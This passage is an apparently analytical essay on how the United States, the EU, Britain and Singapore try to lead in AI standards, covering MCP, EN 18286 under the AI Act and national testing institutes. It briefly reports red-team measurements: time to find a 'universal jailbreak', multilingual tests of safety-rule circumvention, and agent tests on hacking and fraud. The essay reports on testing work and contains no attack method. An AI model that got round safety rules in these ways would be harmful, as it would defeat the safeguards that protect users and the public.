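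In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source software. The fund's board handles money and strategy, and MCP's maintainers decide on technical changes, which anyone may propose in public. Countries have no vote. Such a protocol can still become a formal standard later. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing the components of a piece of software, became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021.

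MCP supports the American case well. An American company solved a problem its customers had, competitors accepted the solution because it was useful, and the government did not have to choose a winner. Its success is weaker evidence that the approach would work for safety, because a company that adopts a connection protocol gets most of the benefit itself.

### Whether the market supplies safety

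Economists would expect companies to adopt fewer safety standards than society needs. Limiting an agent's network access makes it less useful to the company that trains it, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders whose computers the agent might otherwise break into. A developer that publishes an account of its own incident helps competitors avoid the same mistake but damages its own reputation. Markets also tend to standardize security after a product is in use, as happened with MCP. Its first version had no common method for a remote server to check whether a caller had permission to use it. A revision added one in March 2025, after developers had built many servers.

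Supporters of the market can point out that four months is a short delay, and that few formal AI standards set a safety limit either. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, since large customers refuse insecure products, insurers ask questions, and courts can award damages. These pressures work best when a customer notices the harm and can trace it to the supplier, and are weaker for harm to strangers or for rare accidents too large for the company to pay for. The plan lists a lack of clear "governance and risk mitigation standards" among the reasons sectors such as healthcare have been slow to adopt AI, so the shortage may also reduce American companies' sales.

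The public side of the system, which is supposed to fill the gap, is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Staff have left. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August Congress began to ask why.

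Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more of both. The centre has kept producing guidance, including the October practices and the November draft. But guidance does not replace published test results. A voluntary system relies on customers and investors to reward careful developers, and they need independent information to do so. Trump asked the companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor the accord.

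### Chinese models in American companies

The claim that use sets standards raises a different difficulty. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds first that companies across the American economy already use these models widely, and that much of the use is hard to track. It finds second that companies choose the models for their cost, ease of customisation and near-leading performance, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and quality.

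The details come from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

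Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairs are hardly neutral. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. But other evidence also suggests that Chinese models are widely used. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional advisory commission, found that Qwen had the largest family of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with over 100,000 derived versions.

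If the country with the most widely used products sets the standards, then China is setting some of them, even in the American market. A developer who adapts the Chinese model Qwen has to learn its formats, and publishes tools and test results that make Qwen an easier choice for the next developer. The action plan says that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in research, and concludes that America needs leading open models of its own.

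One reply is that using a product and setting a standard are different things. DoorDash can run 25 model families partly because it can swap many of them without rebuilding everything around them. The interfaces are often American even when the model is Chinese. DeepSeek, for instance, offers an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so customers can switch by changing a few lines of code. This should reassure American officials, but it also weakens the plan's central claim, because having the largest ecosystem of models does not automatically bring control of the interfaces people use to reach them.

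The House chairs also reply, in their third finding, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models by collecting the models' answers and training on them. Even if that is right, how the Chinese models became good does little to reduce their influence on the companies that now build on them. The chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They want a national effort to develop American open-weight models, and they would keep the Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Both proposals would have the government try to change an outcome that American companies reached by choosing the cheaper product.

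## The European case for law backed by standards

In the European Union, elected lawmakers decide what a product must achieve, such as not endangering people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and standards bodies work out how a manufacturer can achieve it. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, under what it calls the New Approach, which has long covered toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act extends the method to software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid.

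The argument for backing law with standards starts with dividing decisions between legislators and engineers. A parliament should decide whether an employer may use software that puts older applicants at a disadvantage, since engineers have no mandate to judge whether that is tolerable. But most members of parliament could not work out how many test cases a developer needs to detect the disadvantage, so that decision is better left to engineers who can. Keeping technical details out of the law also makes them easier to update. The AI Act took more than three years to get from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, which is too slow a process to repeat whenever a test method improves.

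Companies also keep some freedom because harmonised standards are voluntary. A company with a better method may use it, but it must still show that it meets the law. By contrast, a company can ignore both the methods and the goals of NIST's framework.

European officials expect the law and its standards to have influence beyond Europe. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally", and the Commission's FAQ adds that harmonised standards will help the EU to "set global benchmarks for trustworthy AI".

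### The Brussels effect and its conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules to other countries without a treaty. It can work through markets, when companies apply EU rules to everything they sell because one version is cheaper than two, or through legislation, when other governments copy an EU law.

Bradford set five conditions for the market route. The market must be too large for companies to give up, and its authorities must be able to enforce the rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since companies would otherwise design their products around another country's rules. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, which is why rules on consumer goods spread more easily than taxes on capital. Finally, a separate version for Europe must be difficult or expensive to make.

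Phone chargers met all five conditions. EU law required new phones sold from the end of 2024 to have a USB-C port, and Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, presumably because making two designs would have cost more than it was worth. The EU's requirement therefore changed phones sold outside Europe, but the port's technical specification was an international IEC standard that came from an industry group.

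AI meets some of the conditions better than others. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the Act applies to any company that sells an AI system there, wherever it is based. Few countries place comparable duties on software for hiring or credit. Enforcement is less certain. Authorities will be able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for most breaches of the high-risk rules. But in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lawmakers acknowledged that the standards, the national supervisors and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

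A separate European version is also easier to make in software than in hardware. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, several months after their American launch, citing a different EU law. A company could switch on extra logging or human review only for its European customers.

Rules about how a company works may be harder to confine to one region than rules about a product. Suppose a firm in Toronto sells software for ranking job applicants in both Canada and Germany. If the same engineers maintain both versions, it would be awkward for them to record design decisions for only one. They could still do so, because the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, lets a company choose which of its AI systems the procedures cover.

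Legislation is also limited as a way to lead in standards, because other countries can borrow the EU's legal categories without borrowing the European standards that explain how to comply with them. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk category.

### EN 18286, from the Act to the Official Journal

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the essential requirements for high-risk AI systems, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system,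 or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

Article 17 still leaves companies much to work out. It calls for a procedure for managing modifications, for example, but a developer that retrains its model every week needs to know who should approve each new version and what evidence they should see. EN 18286 is meant to supply such details.

The process begins with a formal request. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced the request in 2025 to match the law as adopted. The request lists ten subjects, including quality management for providers. It also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society groups take part.

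JTC 21 then drafted the text in its second working group, whose convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents smaller firms. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The observers attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not write the standards.

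In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts JTC 21 had produced. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and how JTC 21 had divided the subjects among them. An early review is worth the effort because a standard that fails its final review may need years of further work.

The public enquiry on EN 18286, then labelled "prEN", opened on 30 October 2025. At this stage, national bodies collect comments, which anyone may send. CEN, like ISO and IEC, allows a draft that needs no technical changes to skip the last vote. EN 18286 went to a further vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

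The Commission next had to decide whether the text did what the law required. It told the Ombudsman that it would use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should fit EU law without reinterpreting it, and should be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet this last condition literally, since Article 17 is about the company and the draft has clauses on both competence and resources. The checklist comes from a system built for products, so reviewers must have applied it with some flexibility.

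As the last step, the Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The decision took effect on 14 October 2026, just under a year after the enquiry on the standard opened.

The Commission can also cite only part of a standard. It did this with EN 18031, on the security of radio equipment, objecting to clauses that let manufacturers offer devices whose users need not set a password. According to a guide on the Spanish digital ministry's site, digital.gob.es, a manufacturer that uses this option loses the presumption of conformity. Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

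These checks matter because goals and technical detail are not always easy to separate. Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", and a standard for judging this also influences how much harm the public will bear. Supporters can reply that the Commission reads the text before it has legal effect and that elected bodies can challenge it afterwards. Critics want the drafting itself to be more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) supports them on this point.

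### What a firm gains, and what it still has to prove

Once Article 17 applies, a Dutch company that sells software for ranking job applicants across the EU must have a quality management system, whether or not it follows EN 18286. If it does follow the standard, authorities must presume that it meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. An inspector in Portugal who doubts the company's procedures has to show what is wrong with them, and the company does not have to persuade each country separately that its procedures are adequate.

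The company also gets a list of tasks. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the draft as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. For the Dutch company, these would include deciding who is responsible for each system, setting out the stages of its life cycle, checking suppliers, and controlling changes after launch. An annex describes how to consult people whose rights the software may affect, such as job applicants.

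But the presumption applies only to legal requirements that a standard covers, according to ETSI's copy of the Commission's checklist. Annex ZA of the standard shows which of its clauses correspond to which provisions of the Act. The draft's clause on environmental sustainability, for example, covers a subject that Article 17 does not mention, so following it may do some good but gives a company no legal protection.

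As with other management-system standards, conforming to EN 18286 proves nothing about the software itself. The company could keep excellent records, train its staff, and still sell a tool that wrongly rejects people over 50. Conformity does not establish that the tool meets Articles 9 to 15 or complies with the laws on discrimination and data protection. If an inspector finds that the company ignores its written procedures, the company does not conform to the standard and cannot rely on the presumption of conformity.

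The draft offers four ways to show that a system meets the essential requirements: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, or a company's own technical solution. In one example, a maker of fall detectors relies on a method it developed in-house after a thorough risk assessment. Because only quality management has been cited so far, most companies will have to use the last two options for Articles 9 to 15, neither of which gives a presumption of conformity. These companies have a recognised way to organise the work but must still defend the results themselves.

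For some companies, the gap also affects who checks their product. Providers of hiring software assess their own systems whichever standards they follow. Under the amended Article 43, makers of certain products already covered by EU safety law may avoid an outside assessor only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the essential requirements for AI. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which is not one of those requirements, so applying it alone does not exempt these makers from outside assessment.

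The legal wording also has a gap. Article 40, which creates the presumption, refers for high-risk systems to Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's 2025 request likewise mentions only Articles 9 to 15 when it explains the presumption. A strict reader could therefore question whether Article 40 gives EN 18286 any effect. Lawmakers evidently think it does, because in 2026 they added a subparagraph on standards that give a presumption for "requirements or obligations" in both sections. Authorities are unlikely to challenge a company that relied in good faith on a citation by the Commission, but no court has settled the question.

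EN 18286 may reduce much of the argument about what an adequate quality management system looks like for providers with little experience of regulated products. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, overstates the standard's importance with the line "This standard changes everything", since the standard covers only one article of the Act.

### Common specifications as the fallback

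A system that relies on standards bodies needs a fallback for when they refuse a request, miss a deadline or produce a poor text. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can then write common specifications itself, with the approval of a committee of member states.

The Commission may do so only if it has asked for a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, failed to deliver on time, neglected fundamental rights, or delivered something that does not match the request. There must also be no cited standard for the requirements in question and no prospect of one within a reasonable period.

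A company that follows common specifications gets a presumption of conformity, just as it would from a harmonised standard. But a company that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which makes common specifications harder to ignore than a voluntary standard. They are also temporary, because the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications when it cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements.

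The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In its reply to the Ombudsman, written some time after September 2025, it expressed concern about the delays in JTC 21 but said it had no plans for common specifications. It preferred to consider guidance for companies, and would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its review.

This caution is reasonable, because officials would have to find the technical knowledge that committees normally get from companies and universities, and companies are more likely to follow a standard willingly if they helped to write it. Yet a fallback that the Commission never uses puts little pressure on the standards bodies to meet their deadlines. The pressure is even weaker if lawmakers can postpone the duties when the standards are late, as they did in 2026.

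### The rest of the programme

EN 18286 is the first of the requested standards to reach the Official Journal. Most of the others were still in development when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman.

| Subject requested | JTC 21 project | Dated stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Working draft in October 2025 |
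| Governance and quality of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Drafts presented in June 2025, in development after September 2025 |
| Record keeping, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | In development after September 2025 |
| Accuracy, robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development after September 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development after September 2025 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development after September 2025 |

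EN 18286 is the first of the standards to appear, but its draft took its definitions of risk, harm and fundamental rights from prEN 18228, the risk management standard, which was still a working draft. If JTC 21 changes those definitions before it finishes prEN 18228, it may have to revise EN 18286 to match. Companies that build their procedures around EN 18286 will probably have to adjust them when the other standards arrive.

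The regulation that amended the Act is dated four weeks after the vote on EN 18286 closed. One amendment stresses that a provider's obligations under Article 17 should be proportionate to its size, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. The draft standard already let providers take their size into account, so this change should cause little trouble. Another amendment allows more small companies to meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, under guidelines that the Commission must write. Some of the firms that EN 18286 would have helped most may therefore follow the guidelines instead.

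More standards will follow for products that fall under several laws. A company that makes a surgical robot has to satisfy the rules for medical devices as well as the AI Act, and may test and document the same thing twice. Lawmakers have now told the Commission to request standards that support compliance with both sets of rules. These are supposed to build on standards already cited under each law, so they will depend on JTC 21 finishing its current work.

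The programme covers high-risk systems but not the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, as the JRC, the Commission's research centre, pointed out in 2024. This omission matters for any claim to lead in AI safety. The standards should apply to a hiring tool built on a large language model, but they are not meant to specify how the developer of that model should test it for dangerous capabilities. For that, the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice.

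### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not serve for Article 17

When the Act entered into force, companies could already buy ISO/IEC 42001, and European policy is to use international standards where possible. Adopting this one would have saved time and pleased companies that already held certificates. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. The European Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because the two texts differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and the purpose of their management systems.

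ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which ISO's management standards usually relate to an organisation's objectives. The effect may be good or bad. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, which includes damage to health and interference with fundamental rights.

Suppose the Dutch company finds that its software wrongly rejects a small number of deaf applicants. If it thinks of risk in terms of its own objectives, it might look at possible complaints, lost customers and bad publicity, and conclude that the problem is minor. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires it to assess effects on individuals and society, but leaves it considerable freedom in deciding what to accept. Under the European definition, the company has to start from the risk to the applicants and leave out its own losses. The draft tells it to consider how many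 people's rights are at risk, whether the damage can be undone, and whether the system puts some groups at particular risk.

The two standards also have different aims. A company uses ISO/IEC 42001 to manage AI responsibly in line with goals that it largely sets for itself. EN 18286 has a narrower purpose, and the draft defines quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements. It notes that this departs from ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, in which quality includes what customers expect. A hiring tool that satisfies employers could still fall short of the Act's requirements if it discriminates against applicants.

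An international standard can therefore be well known and widely certified yet have no legal effect in a large market. The different purpose of ISO/IEC 42001 was enough for the Commission to find it unsuitable, regardless of how well it was written. World Trade Organization rules also allow for such cases. A country that hopes to influence foreign law through ISO and IEC needs a text that addresses what foreign regulators need, as well as a winning vote in SC 42.

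Parts of an international standard may be used more widely than the whole. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of "machine learning model", "training" and "prediction" from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard. Many of its management terms come from the template that ISO uses for all its management-system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. An annex shows how the draft's clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to that standard can reuse much of its existing work. The SC 42 experts who wrote the vocabulary, many of them from outside Europe, therefore helped write a standard that now has effect under EU law.

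### Whether European texts can be exported

Critics of the European approach argue that the features that make a standard useful under EU law make it unattractive elsewhere. The full title of EN 18286 ends with "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". Its draft defines fundamental rights by reference to European law and includes the AI Act among the regulations that every user must consider. A Brazilian company with no European customers that adopted the standard would pay for procedures designed around a law that does not apply to it.

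ISO could not adopt such a text unchanged either, because its rules prohibit standards from requiring compliance with a particular law. European experts would have to remove the legal references and then persuade countries that prefer looser guidance to accept the remaining text. The United States would be hard to convince, because its government objects to burdensome rules in international bodies. The experts who could make the case in SC 42 are often the same people JTC 21 needs to finish its own standards.

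Defenders of the approach can point to the Brussels effect. The Toronto company that sells hiring software in Germany has a reason to follow EN 18286 regardless of the position of Canada's national body, and may decide to use the same procedures at home. On this view, a standard can spread abroad without votes in Geneva if enough exporters need access to the European market.

CEN's rules also require its members in the seven participating countries outside the EU to adopt EN 18286. The British edition is already on sale, and BSI, the British national standards body, recommends it to "any organization" that wants to manage the risks of AI. This is modest evidence of influence, since BSI had to publish the standard and Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Stronger evidence would be a foreign regulator citing the standard, or companies using it for products they do not sell in Europe. It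 is too early to expect much of either, less than two months after the standard's citation.

Medical devices offer a more encouraging precedent. Manufacturers around the world use ISO 13485, an international standard on quality management. Its European edition has annexes that explain how it relates to EU law, while the main text works in any country. A standard can therefore have legal weight in Europe and still be used widely elsewhere. But ISO wrote the text and Europe added the annexes, so the example supports working through ISO from the start more than it supports exporting a finished European standard.

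The disagreement over risk may be easier to resolve than it looks. The European definition is close to the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO and IEC give to committees that write safety standards, and the draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of "hazard" directly from that guide. Europe would be asking SC 42 to apply an idea that ISO and IEC already use, and to treat AI more like a product that can injure people and less like a matter of organisational management. If SC 42 agreed, companies without European customers could use the resulting standard. It would no longer mention the AI Act, and it would have to go through the Commission's review like any other standard to gain legal effect in Europe.

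## The case for leading through testing and measurement

Britain and Singapore have neither a market the size of Europe's nor an AI industry the size of America's or China's. Their governments are betting that a country can still lead if it is unusually good at testing AI and at getting other countries to test it the same way.

Europe needs test methods to apply its rules on accuracy and robustness, and an American hospital needs them to compare two suppliers, but good tests are scarce and few governments can provide them. The World Internet Conference found that most of the countries it assessed were better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. It called for test evidence that countries can compare and review.

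A test can also spread without market power. A regulator in Nairobi can run a British test on an American model without signing a treaty. In doing so, the regulator adopts the test writer's decisions about what counts as a failure and how much help the model gets. Smaller countries may even have an advantage in hosting testing institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that Britain's institute can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

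### Britain's institute and its standards hub

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is a research body inside the science department and has no regulatory powers. Its staff test models before and after release and work with developers to strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute reported that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so.

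UK AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. An Associated Press comparison with the American centre implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced another £120 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists developing technical standards among the uses of the money.

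One of the institute's measures is how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, though every system could still be bypassed in some way. A buyer could use such a number, but it depends on the testers as well as the model, since a less skilled team would take longer and make the same model look safer.

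The institute's software may spread further than its results. Inspect, a free toolkit the institute released in 2024, divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a rule for scoring the answers. It also logs each step, so another laboratory can rerun a test or change one part of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect. They think it could become the industry's usual tool. That would make it a de facto standard like the Model Context Protocol.

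The Alan Turing Institute launched the AI Standards Hub in 2022 with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science. The Hub keeps a database of AI standards, offers training, and helps companies and civil society groups find drafts they could comment on. It does not test models or write standards, so Britain's experts on testing and on standards committees work in separate organisations.

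### Singapore's tests for everyday products

Singapore has concentrated on products that companies already use. Its technology and media regulator, IMDA, launched the testing software AI Verify in 2022 and made it free in 2023. A bank that uses a model to approve loans can run AI Verify on its own computers to compare error rates between groups of customers and check how the model performs on slightly altered data. The bank also answers questions about its procedures and supplies documents as evidence. The software then produces a report, covering 11 principles, that the bank can show to customers or regulators. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so the bank must decide whether a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable.

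AI Verify's original tests suited models that sort or predict, not chatbots. In 2024, Singapore added Project Moonshot, a toolkit for language models. The following year, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that they often had to create their own test data because ready-made benchmarks did not match what their products did. They also had to inspect a system's intermediate steps, since it could make a mistake along the way and still give a correct final answer. Many used one language model to grade another, which is fast, but people need to check the grades.

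Singapore's safety institute has since addressed the same problem in a 2026 paper for other institutes, which discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions and not only the model inside it. This focus suits a country where many companies buy models and few train them.

### The network of institutes

The two countries work through a network that governments founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members changed its name and mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network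 strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that Britain became its coordinator.

The network's new name leaves out "safety", which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in it. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, such as its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST added that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Britain coordinates the network but doesn't necessarily decide what the members write.

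Japan set up its institute in February 2024 and has helped lead two of the network's joint tests. South Korea set one up inside a state electronics laboratory that November, and the network met in Seoul in July 2026. Canada also set up its institute in November 2024, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Its main recent contribution is on how much evaluators should publish. It favours openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons.

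That exception complicates turning tests into standards. A standard has to be available to its users, but once developers can read the test questions, a model may learn the answers in training. For the most dangerous capabilities, a standards body may be able to publish only the procedure and leave the questions with the institutes.

### One method on the way to a standard

In principle, a safety institute develops an evaluation, publishes the method and repeats the evaluation with partners to see whether they get similar results. It then offers the method to a standards body. The network's work on comparable testing shows how much of this has happened in practice.

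The first joint test, in November 2024, was a small trial in which American, British and Singaporean experts examined one of Meta's Llama models. The next, in February 2025, tested how well two open-weight models follow safety rules in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it with six other members, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safety rules. Both people and a language model judged the answers.

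Safeguards varied between languages and kinds of harm. The more important finding for comparability was that the automatic judge agreed with people more often in some languages than in others, so a lower score in Telugu could come from the judge rather than the model. A literal translation could also turn a dangerous request into a merely odd one. The participants concluded that evaluators need translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the automatic judge, and clearer guidelines for the people who check it.

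In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents. Australia's Department of Industry describes the exercise, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The teams were mainly trying to improve the testing method, and treated the models' scores as secondary.

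Agents are hard to compare because small choices by the tester can change the results a great deal. Suppose each attempt an agent makes at a hacking task has an independent 30 per cent chance of success. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 30 per cent, while one that allows five attempts and counts any success will report about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Both figures are correct, but a government that sees only one could badly misjudge the risk.

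The members turned these lessons into their first guidance on best practice, which they completed by July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks that fit a test's purpose and make settings and scoring comparable. It also includes advice on keeping logs and on "capability elicitation", which means adjusting prompts and tools until the model performs as well as it can. Britain coordinated the guidance, which builds partly on a document on benchmark testing from NIST, the American standards agency.

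The guidance is still the network's own document, and the members plan to write more of it, particularly on agents, before submitting anything to a standards committee. If a national body proposed it to SC 42 in January 2027 and SC 42's members approved the project at once, ISO and IEC would give it until about early 2030 to reach final approval. A Technical Specification might be quicker.

### A British text that did become a standard

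Britain has been more successful with a list of security requirements. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity and took it to ETSI, which turned it into a technical specification that spring and then proposed it as a full European standard. The AI Standards Hub explained to British companies how national bodies such as BSI would comment and vote. *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (SecurityWorldMarket, 2026) reports that the national bodies approved it, and ETSI published EN 304 223 on 15 January 2026, less than a year after the British code.

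The standard sets baseline requirements for developers and operators, from a system's design to its retirement, but it isn't a test method. ETSI was still developing the companion document on conformity assessment when the standard came out, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard is also separate from the cybersecurity standard that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act.

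This is good evidence that a medium-sized country can get its text adopted, but weaker evidence for leading through measurement, because the government started from established security practice and did not have to wait for agreement on how to measure a model.

### Three routes proposed in 2024

Safety institutes could take on more of this work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are well placed to do so because they have technical experts, belong to governments and can bring companies and researchers together. National standards bodies usually have few AI specialists and rely on outsiders, which lets industry dominate. The institutes also don't need to sell documents, whereas ISO and IEC charge for most of theirs.

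The paper compares three groups of countries that might write standards together. It rates each for responsiveness (how fast it could write and revise a text), legitimacy and expertise.

| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly American allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
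| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The last example, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), seems a poor choice for the group the paper rates lowest on expertise, because NIST wanted more research on the subject before anyone wrote standards for it.

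Under the paper's proposal, governments could work through more than one group. Allies could draft a text quickly and later submit it to SC 42, where each institute would advise its country's national body. But most institutes would first need a wider mandate and more staff, and the paper names Britain's in particular.

Events since then have partly followed the first route. The network resembles the Seoul group, with Kenya added, and it produced guidance in under two years. But it has not agreed on safety thresholds, which would require members to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as how to measure it. The British institute now has money for technical standards. China remains outside the network, although BSI and Cambridge researchers contributed to the World Internet Conference's report alongside Chinese institutes. This contact is useful, but it falls far short of a text negotiated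 between Washington and Beijing.

### Access by consent

Britain's strategy depends on companies that it does not control. The AI Security Institute has no power to make a developer share a model, and most leading developers are American or Chinese. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners saw them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies."

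*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration reversed its request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is short, but a developer may finish and release a model within a few weeks, and testing it afterwards is too late to prevent the release. Developers also create uncertainty. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

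Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that access resumed and that developers benefit from granting it, since the institute's experts find weaknesses before criminals do. Anyone can also test open-weight models, including most of the leading Chinese ones, without permission, though only after they are released.

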